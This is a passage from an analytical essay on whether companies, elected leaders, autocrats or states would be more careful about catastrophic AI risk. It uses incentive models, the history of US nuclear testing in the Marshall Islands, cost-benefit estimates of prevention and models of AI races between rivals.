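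This leader is still more careful than the company, and would stop at a 4% chance of disaster, while the company would stop at 10%. The leader would also buy the $30 billion safety measure, because they value the $200 billion reduction in expected harm at $50 billion. So elections could produce a government that insists on precautions but doesn't stop the project.

The comparison depends heavily on how soon the gains arrive. If only half of the $200 billion appeared before the leader left office, the gain would equal the expected blame. But AI could produce some political gains very quickly, since construction jobs and rising share prices can come before the technology works.

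The 25% may also be too high. In Healy and Malhotra's data, disaster damage slightly lowered the vote for the president's party, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Earlier research by Achen and Bartels found that voters punished incumbents for droughts and floods. Voters would presumably be angrier about a disaster that resulted from a leader's own decision, if they knew about the decision.

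Term limits weaken the incentive further. A second-term American president can't run again, so elections matter to them only through their party and chosen successor. A party usually outlasts its leader, but voters will punish it for a decision made fifteen years earlier only if they remember who made it.

### Leaders with little left to lose

Elections can also push a leader to take dangerous risks. A president who is losing a war, and expects to lose office if it ends now, may keep fighting even when victory is unlikely. Victory would save the president's career, while a worse defeat would take away only the office the president already expected to lose. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Shareholders of a nearly bankrupt company have a similar incentive, because they would gain from a lucky bet while creditors would bear most of any further loss.

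In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) analyzed the relationship between the public and the head of state as a principal-agent problem, in which the public (the principal) relies on the head of state (the agent) to act for it. They thought the problem was especially acute in foreign interventions, where the head of state is likely to know much more than the public.

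Suppose a leader considering an AI project cares only about winning the next election. A disaster before the election would guarantee defeat, but otherwise the project would add five percentage points to the leader's chance of winning. A leader with an 80% chance without the project would accept up to about a 6% risk of disaster before the election, while one with a 20% chance would accept up to 20%, twice the company's limit. The size of the disaster would not matter to either leader, as long as it was bad enough to lose the election.

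Leaders usually care about more than staying in office, and an AI project may take too long to rescue a failing campaign. A desperate leader could more easily gamble by dropping a safety rule or rushing a system into use before a vote.

Voters would struggle to tell whether a leader was reckless. A leader might have seen secret intelligence or a company's internal test results, and could claim that these justified a risky project. Voters could judge the decision only by its outcome. But a project with a 2% chance of disaster avoids disaster 98% of the time, so voters would usually conclude that a reckless leader had been wise.

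### A leader's share of the gains and losses

*Political Bias and War* (2007), by the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli, gives a simple measure of the gap between a leader's interests and a country's. In the paper's model, a leader controls a share a of the country's wealth, which a war would put at risk, and would receive a share a′ of anything the country won. The leader's political bias is B = a′/a. An unbiased leader has a B of 1 and weighs the gains and losses in the same proportion as the whole country does.

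Suppose a country with wealth w is considering an attack on a country with wealth W and would win with probability p. Fighting costs each side a fraction C of its wealth, and the winner takes a fraction G of what the loser has. If the two countries can't make a deal, the leader attacks when

B × p × G × W > [C + (1 − p) × G] × w.

The left-hand side is the expected gain multiplied by the leader's bias, and the right-hand side is the expected loss. If each country has wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning, C is 10% and G is 30%, then the expected gain is 15 and the expected loss is 25. War is a bad idea for the country, but a leader whose bias is above 1.67 will start one. For example, a leader who controlled 1% of the country's wealth but would receive 2% of the spoils would have a bias of 2.

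The same ratio can describe decisions about AI. The company in the worked case receives half of its country's gain but would bear at most 5% of the total harm, so its bias is 10. With these numbers, a decision-maker's bias also equals the percentage chance of disaster at which it would stop.

| Decision-maker | Share of the gain | Share of the loss | Bias | Stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 50% | 5% | 10 | 10% |
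| A leader who expects blame a quarter of the time | 100% | 25% | 4 | 4% |
| A state that counts everything | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1% |
| An official who gets half the credit and all the blame | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5% |

The official in the last row would be too careful. Jackson and Morelli allow for this, since a democratic leader who would lose office over a lost war might worry more about losing than the country should. An official who licensed AI systems might be in a similar position, because the public would remember a disaster and hardly notice a useful product. Such an official would sometimes refuse projects that were worth the risk, but would be a good person to put in charge if the only goal were to prevent a catastrophe.

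Voters may prefer a leader who is biased toward war. In Jackson and Morelli's model, when countries can pay each other to keep the peace, at least one of them chooses such a leader, because that leader can demand a larger payment. The strategy can backfire if the other country turns out to be stronger than the voters thought.

### Office, wealth, liberty and life

Political leaders and AI executives can both lose their jobs, but executives may expect to keep theirs for longer. An American president can win only two terms, while Anthropic's founders, who hold a special class of shares, have no term limit. A founder who planned to stay for twenty years would still be there to take the blame for nearly any disaster in the worked case. If time in the job were all that mattered, the founder would have more reason than the president to be careful.

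Executives also have far more money at stake. Suppose a founder owns 2% of the company in the worked case. The project would add $2 billion to the founder's fortune, and a disaster would wipe out $20 billion. A 2% chance of losing $20 billion is an expected loss of $400 million, which is less than the $2 billion gain, so a founder who compared only these amounts would go ahead. The founder might dread ruin more than this comparison reflects, but would refuse only if losing the $20 billion mattered fifty times as much as gaining the $2 billion. A president's salary barely depends on the project, although a president who owned shares in AI companies would have some of the founder's incentives.

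Neither political leaders nor company executives have much reason to fear prison for a risk taken in good faith. Limited liability doesn't protect executives who commit crimes, but going ahead with a dangerous project isn't necessarily a crime, especially if the government has approved it. American presidents have further protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that nobody can sue a president for damages over official acts, and in 2024 that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for those acts.

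A president and a billionaire company founder have the same personal stake in avoiding human extinction, because both would die, along with everyone they care about. In a smaller disaster, the president could retreat to a bunker and the founder could fly somewhere safer, but neither could escape extinction.

Self-preservation is probably too weak to stop either a founder or a political leader. If a tenth of the possible disasters in the worked case would kill everyone, the project carries a 0.2% chance of extinction. A founder who valued their own life at $100 billion would count that as an expected loss of $200 million, a tenth of what they would gain from the project. People who seek high office often accept larger risks. Assassins have killed four of the 45 people who have served as president of the United States, yet many people still run for the office.

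Personal stakes also depend on age if the disaster may be years away. In October 2026 Donald Trump is 80 and Sam Altman is 41. If the disaster came fifteen years later, Altman would be much more likely to be among the victims.

Political leaders may care about their grandchildren, their country or their place in history, but holding public office doesn't create these concerns, and company founders can have them too.

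### When the public is paying attention

Elections are only one part of public accountability. Courts, legislatures, the press and citizens themselves also make officials answer for their decisions. A journalist or a legislative committee can make a leader defend a project long before anyone is hurt. Companies face some of this scrutiny, but a government usually has to explain itself to more people, and voters can remove it.

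*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports a survey of 5,023 U.S. adults. Half said the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, and only 10% said they were more excited than concerned.

Such answers give a politician limited guidance. The question didn't mention catastrophe, so people who say they are concerned may be thinking about jobs, schoolwork or fake videos. They also didn't have to say how much economic growth they would give up for safety, or whether the issue would change their vote. Gilens and colleagues at least told people that they might have to pay higher taxes.

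Concern about an issue can affect elections when the issue is prominent. Healy and Malhotra cite research by Berry and Howell, who found that voters turned against school board members when test scores fell, but only when the media had drawn attention to education. They also cite Besley and Burgess, who found that Indian politicians responded more aggressively to crises in places with a more active press. Gilens and colleagues describe a large American city that flooded shortly before a mayoral election. Opposition to the mayor was associated with residents' views on whether government policies had left their neighborhood better or worse prepared.

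So if AI danger became prominent, officials would have a reason to act before a catastrophe. Weil's near misses could matter even if no court awarded damages for them, because voters would have a frightening incident to ask officials about.

But public attention doesn't always lead to prevention. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that the government had shifted toward relief partly because critics had complained about how it treated victims after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the federal government spent heavily on equipment and training for firefighters, mostly because of terrorism. Other spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, and Hurricane Katrina struck the following year.

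A government that responded to AI incidents in this way would get better at preventing incidents like the last one. If a chatbot helped someone commit fraud, voters might demand rules against fraud and ignore less familiar dangers.

### Rulers who don't face elections

Autocrats may expect to rule for decades, so they can't leave a distant disaster to a successor as easily as a president can. This might make them more careful, but only if they also expect some punishment when the disaster comes, and autocrats who control the press and the courts may escape it.

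Suppose an autocrat in the worked case expects a 75% chance of still being in power when disaster strikes, compared with the elected leader's 25%. If the elected leader is sure to be blamed and the autocrat has only a one in five chance of losing power over it, the autocrat counts 15% of the harm. The autocrat's bias is then 6.7, compared with 4 for the elected leader and 10 for the company. The autocrat would need at least a one in three chance of losing power to be as careful as the elected leader. These numbers are invented, but they show that expecting to stay in power longer makes a ruler more careful only if somebody can hold that ruler responsible.

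Autocrats may also keep more of the gains. Jackson and Morelli give the example of an authoritarian leader who takes a disproportionate share of the spoils of war. An AI system that helped a ruler watch dissidents could be worth more to the ruler than to the country, which would raise the ruler's bias even if the economic benefits were widely shared.

Some evidence from war suggests that democratic leaders are more careful. Democracies seldom fight each other, and they tend to win their wars against autocracies. Jackson and Morelli's explanation of both facts assumes that democratic leaders have less political bias, which makes them avoid wars they are likely to lose. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that democratic leaders have more to fear from losing a war because they need the support of more people. But shared norms could also explain peace between democracies, and the facts about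 war don't show which explanation is right. This evidence may also apply less well to AI, because a lost war is hard to hide and voters can notice it without understanding a technical risk.

Autocrats can suffer far more than elected leaders if they lose power. A defeated president usually retires, whereas a fallen dictator may face exile, prison or execution. Fear of that could make a secure dictator avoid anything that might lead to an uprising. It could also make an insecure one gamble more recklessly for even a small chance of keeping power, since losing it might mean death.

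An autocrat convinced that an AI project was too dangerous could stop it without persuading a legislature. But an autocrat who wasn't convinced would probably hear fewer objections than an elected leader would, because officials and engineers who contradict a dictator risk punishment worse than losing their jobs.

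## How much of the harm falls on people a government does not answer to?

Voters, courts and journalists can make a government somewhat careful about harm to its own citizens. But an AI disaster in one country could also kill foreigners and harm people who haven't been born yet, none of whom can vote there. A government that counts only harm to the people it answers to treats harm to everyone else as an externality, as a company does.

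### A country's share of a worldwide disaster

The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population and 26% of its GDP (Bostrom 2025, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*). The AI project in the worked case would do $400 billion of expected harm worldwide. About $17 billion of that would fall on Americans if the harm were distributed in proportion to population, or $104 billion if it were distributed in proportion to GDP. Both figures are below the $200 billion that the project would bring the country, so a US government that ignored harm to foreigners would go ahead unless more than half of the harm fell on Americans.

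| Decision-maker | Share of the harm it counts | Expected loss it counts | Chance of disaster at which it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, if harm follows population | 4.2% | $17 billion | 24% |
| The company | 5% | $20 billion | 10% |
| US government, if harm follows GDP | 26% | $104 billion | 3.8% |
| A state that counts everything | 100% | $400 billion | 1% |

If the harm were spread in proportion to population, this government would be less careful than the company, because it would count slightly less of the harm and have twice as much to gain. It would also reject the $30 billion safety measure, which would save Americans only $8.4 billion in expected harm. If the harm were spread in proportion to GDP, the measure would save them $52 billion and the government would pay for it.

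The share of harm that falls at home depends on the kind of disaster. Deaths in a pandemic might be distributed roughly by population, while losses from a cyberattack on banks would probably be distributed more by GDP. If an accident mostly affected the developer's own country, the home share could easily exceed the 50% threshold. A smaller country hosting the same project would usually bear a smaller share than the United States.

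Ignoring foreigners can also make a government too strict, because foreigners benefit from AI. If the project brought foreigners $300 billion on top of the country's $200 billion, it would be worth the risk for the world, but a government whose citizens bore 60% of the harm would still refuse it.

Future people are in a weaker position than foreigners, whose own governments can complain for them. American regulators count future harm, but they discount it by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, partly because money invested now would grow. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the rates in official guidance go up to 7%. A trillion dollars of harm fifty years from now counts as $34 billion today at that rate, and as $228 billion at 3%.

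### Nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands

American nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands, in the Pacific, shows what a government may do when nearly all of the harm falls on outsiders. The United States exploded 67 nuclear devices there between 1946 and 1958. Their combined force was about 7,200 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the UN human rights office's report *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (OHCHR, 2024).

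The US government chose Bikini Atoll as its test site in January 1946. It asked the inhabitants to leave temporarily for "the good of mankind and to end all world wars", and moved 167 of them to another atoll, where they were later reported to be starving. It eventually settled them on Kili, a small island without a lagoon for fishing. Some Bikinians went home after the government declared the atoll habitable in 1968, but they had to leave again in 1978 because radioactive cesium was building up in their bodies. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the scientific work on the first atomic bombs, questioned the need for the tests in 1946 because he thought laboratory work would provide more useful information.

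In 1947 the islands became a United Nations trust territory under American administration. This gave the United States a duty to protect the health of the islanders, who had no vote in American elections.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested its most powerful hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini. Fallout drifted over several inhabited atolls, where children reportedly played in debris that looked like snow. The government took two to three days to evacuate three of the atolls. It never evacuated a fourth, Ailuk, although it knew that radiation there would exceed the permitted limits. Officials decided that "the effort required" was "too great" compared with the potential risk to health.

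That May, the islanders petitioned the UN's Trusteeship Council to stop the tests or, if the tests were absolutely necessary, to make sure the Americans took every possible precaution. The United States carried out another test the following week. Its representative later told the Council that it could not have done some of these experiments with less danger anywhere else under American jurisdiction. The islanders petitioned again in 1956, and the United States conducted 49 more tests after that.

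The American representative had a point. Even a government that counted everyone equally might have tested hydrogen bombs on remote atolls, because fewer people lived nearby. But it probably would have made the effort to evacuate Ailuk.

### What the islanders received

When the trusteeship ended in 1986, the United States accepted responsibility for compensating the islanders and provided a $150 million fund as full settlement of all past, present and future claims. In return, the islanders could no longer sue the US government, its contractors or its citizens over the tests. The government had in effect given itself a form of limited liability. The Marshall Islands could ask Congress for more money if new damage came to light, but Congress didn't have to agree.

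A Nuclear Claims Tribunal in the Marshall Islands decided how much compensation victims should get. People claiming for illness had to show only that they had lived in the islands during the tests and had one of the listed diseases. By December 2004, the tribunal had awarded more than $85 million to 1,917 people and paid $71 million of it (Lum, Thomas and colleagues, 2005, *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress*). More than 40% of them had died before receiving full payment. The tribunal also lacked the money to pay property awards of $563 million to Bikini and $386 million to Enewetak, the other test site.

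The tribunal ran out of money in 2009. More than $23 million in injury awards and $2.2 billion in property awards remained unpaid, according to the Marshall Islands' National Nuclear Commission, cited in BenarNews' *UN report highlights scars of US nuclear testing in Marshall Islands*.

The property awards may have been too generous. Lum and colleagues, writing for Congress, thought the tribunal's general method was reasonable but that it had used inflated rents to value the lost land. Even if the awards were twice as large as they should have been, about a billion dollars would still be owed. The United States also spent money outside the tribunal, and puts its total assistance to the affected communities at about $850 million. Marshallese officials objected to an earlier official tally because much of the money had paid for American radiation research.

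American victims of nuclear testing have had more help from Congress. Since 1990 the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act has compensated people who lived downwind of the Nevada test site and developed certain cancers, along with uranium miners and people who took part in tests. The act specifically excludes citizens of the Marshall Islands. The Department of Justice's *Awards to Date 08/25/2025* (2025) lists 42,585 approved claims worth $2.74 billion, about half of it for people who lived downwind.

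The amounts per person were similar at first, with $50,000 for an American who had lived downwind and an average injury award of about $44,000 in the Marshall Islands. But Congress treated the two groups differently when money ran short. It provided $11 million for American claims in 2001, and when that proved too little it added "such sums as may be necessary". The Marshall Islands had asked Congress for more money in 2000. The State Department concluded in 2004 that the request didn't meet the terms of the settlement, and OHCHR found twenty years later that Congress still hadn't acted on it.

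Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025) reports that in 2025 Congress raised the payment for Americans who had lived downwind of nuclear tests to $100,000 and included people from New Mexico. Arms Control Association's *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims* reports that Republican leaders supported the change partly because Senator Josh Hawley, who wanted it, was a key swing vote on a larger spending bill. The Marshallese have no senator who could use a vote this way on their behalf.

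Still, the Americans who lived downwind could vote, and their government exposed them to fallout anyway. It didn't offer them compensation until 1990, and people in New Mexico waited another 35 years. Being able to vote seems to have helped victims get compensation, but it didn't prevent the harm.

The settlement also left later generations with little. The *Section 177 Agreement*, which set its terms, was supposed to provide for the consequences of the tests "in perpetuity", but the tribunal's money lasted 23 years. Some of the plutonium left in the islands has a half-life of 24,000 years. The US Department of Energy says radiation doses are now below the general international safety limit, though the Marshallese dispute how much danger remains. *Addressing Nuclear Legacy in the Marshall Islands* (Narita and Abe, 2026) points out that there are fewer survivors over time but more descendants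 who may be affected. Claims also get harder to prove as people move and records disappear.

### How much present citizens would gain from prevention

Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government spends far less on reducing catastrophic risk than the interests of its own living citizens would justify. This suggests that ignoring foreigners and future people is not the main reason that governments do so little about such risk.

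Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect it to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. Americans alive today would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, so the package is worth about $517 billion to them.

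Most of these assumptions are deliberately cautious. With a 0.5-point reduction in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the package would be worth more than twenty times its cost. The reduction in risk is the weakest figure, because no one has observed a catastrophe of this kind or measured how well the package would prevent one. The package would still pay for itself if it reduced the risk by just over 0.06 points.

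The economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with the $10 million that US agencies typically use for the value of a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the US produces per person in a year. How much a country should spend then depends on how much of the risk that spending can remove.

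In his model, if a country spends x, the remaining risk of extinction is

(1 − φ)δ + φδe^(−αx),

where δ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove, and α measures how well the spending works. His main case has a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. Jones gives no weight to future generations. The country should then spend 15.8% of its GDP on prevention every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%.

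Jones's estimates vary widely with the assumptions. He ran 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk between 0% and 2% and how much of it spending could remove. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. In his main case, the best level would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

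Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. That is about 300 times the amount in Shulman and Thornley's package, which includes up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, or $1 billion a year. It is hard to see how AI safety research could usefully spend $310 billion a year any time soon. But even $1 billion a year would be ten times Shulman and Thornley's upper limit for current spending on catastrophic AI risk, though that limit relies on a 2020 estimate.

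If these calculations are even roughly right, low spending can't be explained only by governments ignoring foreigners and future people, because present citizens would also benefit from much more prevention than they get. Shulman and Thornley suggest that people find such disasters hard to imagine, and that anyone who campaigns for prevention bears much of the burden for a tiny share of the benefit. They also think politicians have little incentive to act, which would make sense if most disasters would happen after they left office.

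But counting future people raises the best level of spending in Jones's main case from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. He adds as many future people as are alive now and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today. A government that ignored future people would spend about half of what it should, but still far more than governments spend now.

Ignoring foreigners matters less if a disaster could kill everyone. If, as before, a tenth of the possible disasters in the worked case would cause extinction, the chance of extinction is 0.2%. Extinction would kill about 330 million Americans, so at $10 million per life the expected loss would be $6.6 trillion, 33 times what the country would gain. A value derived from small risks may not apply to the death of a whole country. But even at a tenth of that value, a US government that cared only about Americans would have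 good reason to refuse the project.

A government that answers only to its present citizens would have much less reason to refuse a project that might kill millions of people abroad and thousands at home, or one whose harm would appear only after they had died.

### Foreigners' power over companies

A company can ignore harm to its own country as easily as harm abroad, while a government at least has voters who would object to harm at home. The company in the worked case counts $20 billion of expected loss wherever the victims live, as long as they can make the company pay.

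But foreigners may have more power over a company than over another country's government. According to Bostrom, other governments could influence an American AI company by buying voting shares, restricting its products in their own countries, pressing the US government to act, or signing agreements that gave them legal recourse. As a last resort, they could seize data centers on their territory. Their citizens could refuse to buy from the company or work for it.

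For example, suppose half of the company's $100 billion gain in the worked case came from foreign customers, and their governments would ban its product unless it bought the $30 billion safety measure. The company would then buy the measure to keep that $50 billion. A secret military project would have no foreign customers, so the threat of a ban would not affect it.

This power belongs mainly to large, rich countries. Losing its sales in the Marshall Islands would hardly affect the company, and people in poor countries can't buy many shares. Foreign governments also have to know about a danger before they can demand precautions.

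A state can also protect companies from foreigners' claims, as the 1986 settlement protected contractors that had worked on the nuclear tests. An AI company that worked for a government might get similar protection.

### Treaties, retaliation and constitutions

Treaties can make a government take some account of harm abroad. The trusteeship agreement gave the United States a duty to protect the Marshallese, but they had no effective way to enforce it. The Trusteeship Council mostly accepted American assurances that the tests would be safe. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was more effective. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and any nuclear power that signed it could resume testing if another broke it. But it came five years after the last American test in the Marshall Islands.

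Countries can also share the cost of prevention. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and reduces the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They cautiously estimate that it is worth $646 billion to the United States, so a government that cared only about Americans would refuse to pay for it alone but would pay half if other countries paid the rest. Without an agreement, each country might wait for the others to pay.

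Foreign governments could also threaten to retaliate. In the worked case, if the harm were spread across countries in proportion to GDP, the US government would count $104 billion of it, so foreign sanctions would have to cost the United States more than $96 billion to make the government stop the project. If the harm were spread in proportion to population, they would have to cost about $183 billion. A group of large economies might be able to impose such costs, but cutting trade would also hurt the group, and some of its members might want the project's benefits.

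A government may count harm to foreigners because its own citizens care about them. The Biden administration included harm outside the United States when it estimated the damage done by a ton of carbon dioxide, and Shulman and Thornley say this changed the balance of costs and benefits for important decisions, such as rules for power plants. The first Trump administration had counted only domestic harm, so whether the US government counts harm to foreigners depends partly on elections in which they can't vote.

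People who care about future generations may also be willing to pay to protect them. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if Americans would each give $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on things like refuges where some people could survive a catastrophe. That is small compared with the $646 billion benefit of their main package, but it would pay for measures that do little for people alive today.

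Some constitutions go further and give the state a duty to future generations. Germany's requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life with future generations in mind. In 2021 its Constitutional Court ruled that part of the country's climate law was unconstitutional because it left too much of the cut in emissions until after 2030. Parliament soon adopted stricter targets. This shows that a court can make a government plan beyond the next election, although the young Germans who won the case were already alive and defending their own future freedom. A court, like voters, would also find an AI project harder to judge than a schedule for cutting emissions. The duty also did little for foreigners. People from Bangladesh and Nepal had brought a complaint against the climate law too, and the court rejected it.

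## Does rivalry between states outweigh their reasons for caution?

A state might count every death that an AI project could cause anywhere in the world, either because of its constitution or because its voters cared about foreigners. Even then, it might go ahead with the project if it feared that another country would succeed first.

### A careful state with a rival

In the worked case, a state that counts everything loses $200 billion on balance by going ahead, because the project brings $200 billion and does $400 billion of expected harm. Holding back costs nothing if nobody else is competing. But suppose holding back gives a rival country a 50% chance of a lead in AI, and the state would count this lead as a $600 billion loss, perhaps because the rival could then take over its export markets or make military threats. Holding back now has an expected cost of $300 billion, so the state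 expects to lose less by going ahead, even though it counts all the harm.

Now suppose the rival has an identical project, which adds its own 2% risk, and reasons the same way. If both go ahead, neither gets a lead, but each state counts $800 billion of expected harm from the two projects. One state's expected results are then as follows.

| | The rival holds back | The rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
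| This state holds back | $0 | −$700 billion |
| This state goes ahead | −$200 billion | −$600 billion |

This state does best to match its rival's choice, though it still loses if both go ahead. An agreement to hold back saves each of them $600 billion, and each would keep to it as long as it trusted the other to do the same. A state that counts the harm therefore has a strong reason to seek one.

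Trust wouldn't be enough if each state also wanted the lead for itself. Suppose a state that went ahead alone had a 50% chance of gaining a lead worth $600 billion. Its result in the bottom left of the table would rise from −$200 billion to +$100 billion, so it would be tempted to cheat. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. The agreement would then need inspections, and penalties that cost a cheat more than $100 billion.

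Rivalry can also make a state skimp on precautions. The $30 billion safety measure prevents $200 billion of expected harm, so a state in a race would still buy it if it caused no delay. But if the delay from extra testing raised the rival's chance of a lead by more than 28 percentage points, the state would lose more than it gained in safety.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off between speed and safety mathematically. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

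Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, which means that no team could gain by changing only its own choice, each of n teams chooses

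s = μ / (e × n),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

If two teams, with μ equal to 1, both start at full safety, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by about one point. At an enmity of 1, winning is worth 1 more than losing, so the cut brings an expected gain of 0.01. It also adds one point of disaster risk in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain is larger, so both teams make the cut. As both become less safe, winning is worth less because it is more likely to end in disaster. They stop cutting at a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster.

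At an enmity of 0.5, winning is worth 0.5 more than losing. A team's first cut in safety would gain it 0.005 and lose it 0.005, so both teams stay fully safe. At an enmity of 0.75, the chance of disaster is 33%. Higher enmity lowers safety because a team that dreads its rival's success will accept more danger to prevent it.

More competitors also make the race more dangerous. Five teams with an enmity of 1 would have an 80% chance of disaster. More surprisingly, knowing about rivals' progress also raises the risk. If the two teams knew each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster would be 67% at an enmity of 1, and 42% even at an enmity of 0.5, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. This is a problem for states, which learn about each other's capabilities by spying and would learn more from the inspections needed to enforce an agreement. Armstrong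 and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

The percentages depend on μ, which measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks, so they aren't forecasts. If μ were 2, two teams that knew nothing about their capabilities would be fully safe even at an enmity of 1.

### Are states worse enemies than companies?

People often assume countries are more hostile to each other than companies are. A company that loses a race can sell itself to the winner, its staff can change jobs, and its shareholders may already own shares in the winner. A country defeated in war may have no similar way to limit its losses, and no court can reliably protect it from the winner.

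But enmity in the model depends on how bad a rival's success would be compared with a disaster, and limited liability caps what a company's shareholders can lose in a disaster. In the worked case, if a rival's success would bankrupt the company, its shareholders would lose $1 trillion, the same as in a disaster, so their enmity is 1. A state that counts all $20 trillion of harm has an enmity of 0.04, because it fears a disaster far more than a rival's lead.

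| Decision-maker | Own success | Rival's success | Disaster | Enmity | Chance of disaster when two such teams race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that a rival would bankrupt | +$100 billion | −$1 trillion | −$1 trillion | 1 | 50% |
| US government that counts 4.2% of the harm | +$200 billion | −$600 billion | −$840 billion | 0.77 | 35% |
| Company that would lose half its value to a rival | +$100 billion | −$500 billion | −$1 trillion | 0.55 | 8% |
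| US government that counts 26% of the harm | +$200 billion | −$600 billion | −$5.2 trillion | 0.15 | 0% |
| State that counts everything | +$200 billion | −$600 billion | −$20 trillion | 0.04 | 0% |

In the last column, which uses the simplest version of the model (μ = 1), rivalry appears most dangerous when the competitors ignore most of the harm, whether they are companies or states. A state that ignores harm to foreigners may therefore race much as a company does.

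The table would look different if the state feared its rival more. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance and the West doesn't, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Taken literally, that implies an enmity above 1, unless he thinks other disasters are very unlikely. A state that counts everything would have to regard its rival's success as a loss of $9.9 trillion to reach an enmity of even 0.5. A government that expected to be conquered might well do so.

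### Does a worse disaster deter anyone?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest could lead states to stop racing if the potential disaster were bad enough. In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A state that races advances faster but brings a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers.

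If each state thinks a catastrophe would be much worse than losing the race, both pause. If each fears the other's lead more than a catastrophe, both race, and this is most likely when they are almost level. Between these cases, both would rather pause together than race together, but each needs to trust the other to pause. The leading state may also pause because it expects to win anyway, while the weaker one races to catch up.

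Companies might behave similarly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that would both stop earning profits if either caused a disaster. In one pattern of play, the firm behind always races, while the firm in front races until it is a certain distance past what safety research can handle, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. But under some conditions, both firms race forever.

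*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to the much bleaker conclusion that when the winner takes nearly everything and everyone shares the disaster, the size of the disaster has no effect on whether a player races. A greater risk even makes racing rational under a wider range of conditions.

The disagreement probably depends on whether one competitor can reduce the total risk by stopping. In the table for two states, each project adds its own 2% risk, so a state that stops prevents $400 billion of expected harm. But if its rival would run the same project instead, stopping prevents none of that harm, so the size of the disaster no longer affects the choice, even if it would kill everyone.

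Even then, a bigger potential disaster makes an agreement more valuable, because only an agreement could prevent it. So fear of catastrophe may do a lot to bring a state to negotiations even if it does little to make the state stop on its own. American and Chinese officials were considering formal talks about AI in 2026.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising, and cite polls in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for that policy. Polls of the public also don't measure what the two governments fear, which is what the model depends on.

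### The missile gap

A state's choice in a race can depend on small differences in its estimate of the rival's chance of a lead. With a $600 billion loss at stake, the state in the worked case holds back if its estimate is 30% and goes ahead if it is 40%. Few people outside the intelligence agencies could tell which estimate was right.

When states frame AI as a national-security issue, they treat it chiefly as a source of advantage or danger in their rivalry with other states, which makes these estimates very important. This framing can also allow capture, in which officials come to serve the agencies or companies that benefit from a policy instead of the public.

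In the late 1950s, many American officials and journalists wrongly believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. An American intelligence estimate from early 1960 predicted 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961, far above the actual number. The Air Force, which would operate most of America's own long-range missiles, tended to give higher estimates than the Army and Navy. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on closing this "missile gap".

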